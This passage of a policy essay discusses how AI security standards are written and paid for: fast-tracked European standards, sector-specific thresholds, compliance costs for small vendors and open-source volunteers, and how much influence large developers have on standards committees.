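Speeding up standards has drawbacks. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional measure, to skip the final vote on delayed AI standards if the public consultation went well. They would address any comments in the next version, so a reviewer could point out a mistake and still see it in the published standard. Mitch and colleagues add that a hurried standard may lock in a practice before anyone knows whether it is the best one.

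Galisai (2026) proposes a general standard that would set the process and the evidence a company must produce, with separate documents setting the thresholds for each sector. A limit on leaks from hospital assistants could then change without reopening the rules for other sectors. The draft of prEN 18282 also allows some flexibility. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a vendor may use an alternative if it can justify the choice in its technical documentation. This keeps the standard usable as methods change, but it also gives a reluctant vendor room to dispute what is reasonably attainable.

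### Who pays, and who writes the rules

Fixed costs are hardest on small companies. If an independent assessment costs £40,000, a vendor with 2,000 customers can recover it by charging each £20, but a vendor with 20 customers would have to charge each £2,000. Mitch and colleagues report that security rules have deterred some small businesses from defence work, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees. The US government responded with free advice and training.

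FedRAMP's approach would help more, because it sets lighter requirements for services where a breach would do less damage. An AI baseline could set light requirements for a chatbot that recommends shoes and much stricter ones for an agent that makes payments, whatever the size of the vendor. A two-person company selling a payment agent would still face high compliance costs, which seems right because its customers could lose as much money as a large vendor's.

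Volunteers who publish open-source software have no customers to charge. A baseline could require them only to provide a contact address for reporting flaws, and place the duty to test on the company that sells a product containing their work. That company earns money from the product and knows how its customers use it. But nobody would then have a duty to test a tool that people download and run themselves.

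Large vendors can also afford to send staff to years of committee meetings, where they may favour rules that they already meet and their smaller rivals cannot. They may also keep the rules weak. A review of the electricity industry's own cybersecurity standards found that they did not fully cover a leading standards organisation's best practices. In Europe, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission how transparent and inclusive the writing of AI standards was. According to CEN and CENELEC, consumer representatives took part in EN 18286 from the beginning. This shows that outsiders can take part, but not how much influence they have.

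Excluding the large vendors would be a mistake, because they run the systems and know which controls work. Mitch and colleagues warn that government may lack the expertise to write and update the requirements alone. But their proposed consortium would give vendors too much influence. Leading developers and security experts would have seats, government would have non-voting seats, and no seats would be reserved for customers or victims.

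The electricity industry's present arrangement is a better model. Companies draft the standards, and a federal regulator must approve them before they become mandatory. For AI, developers could draft the tests and reporting rules, and a public body could approve them or send them back. Deployers, small vendors and organisations that agents have broken into would need votes on the drafts, and probably money for travel and staff time, since few of them could otherwise afford to attend meetings.
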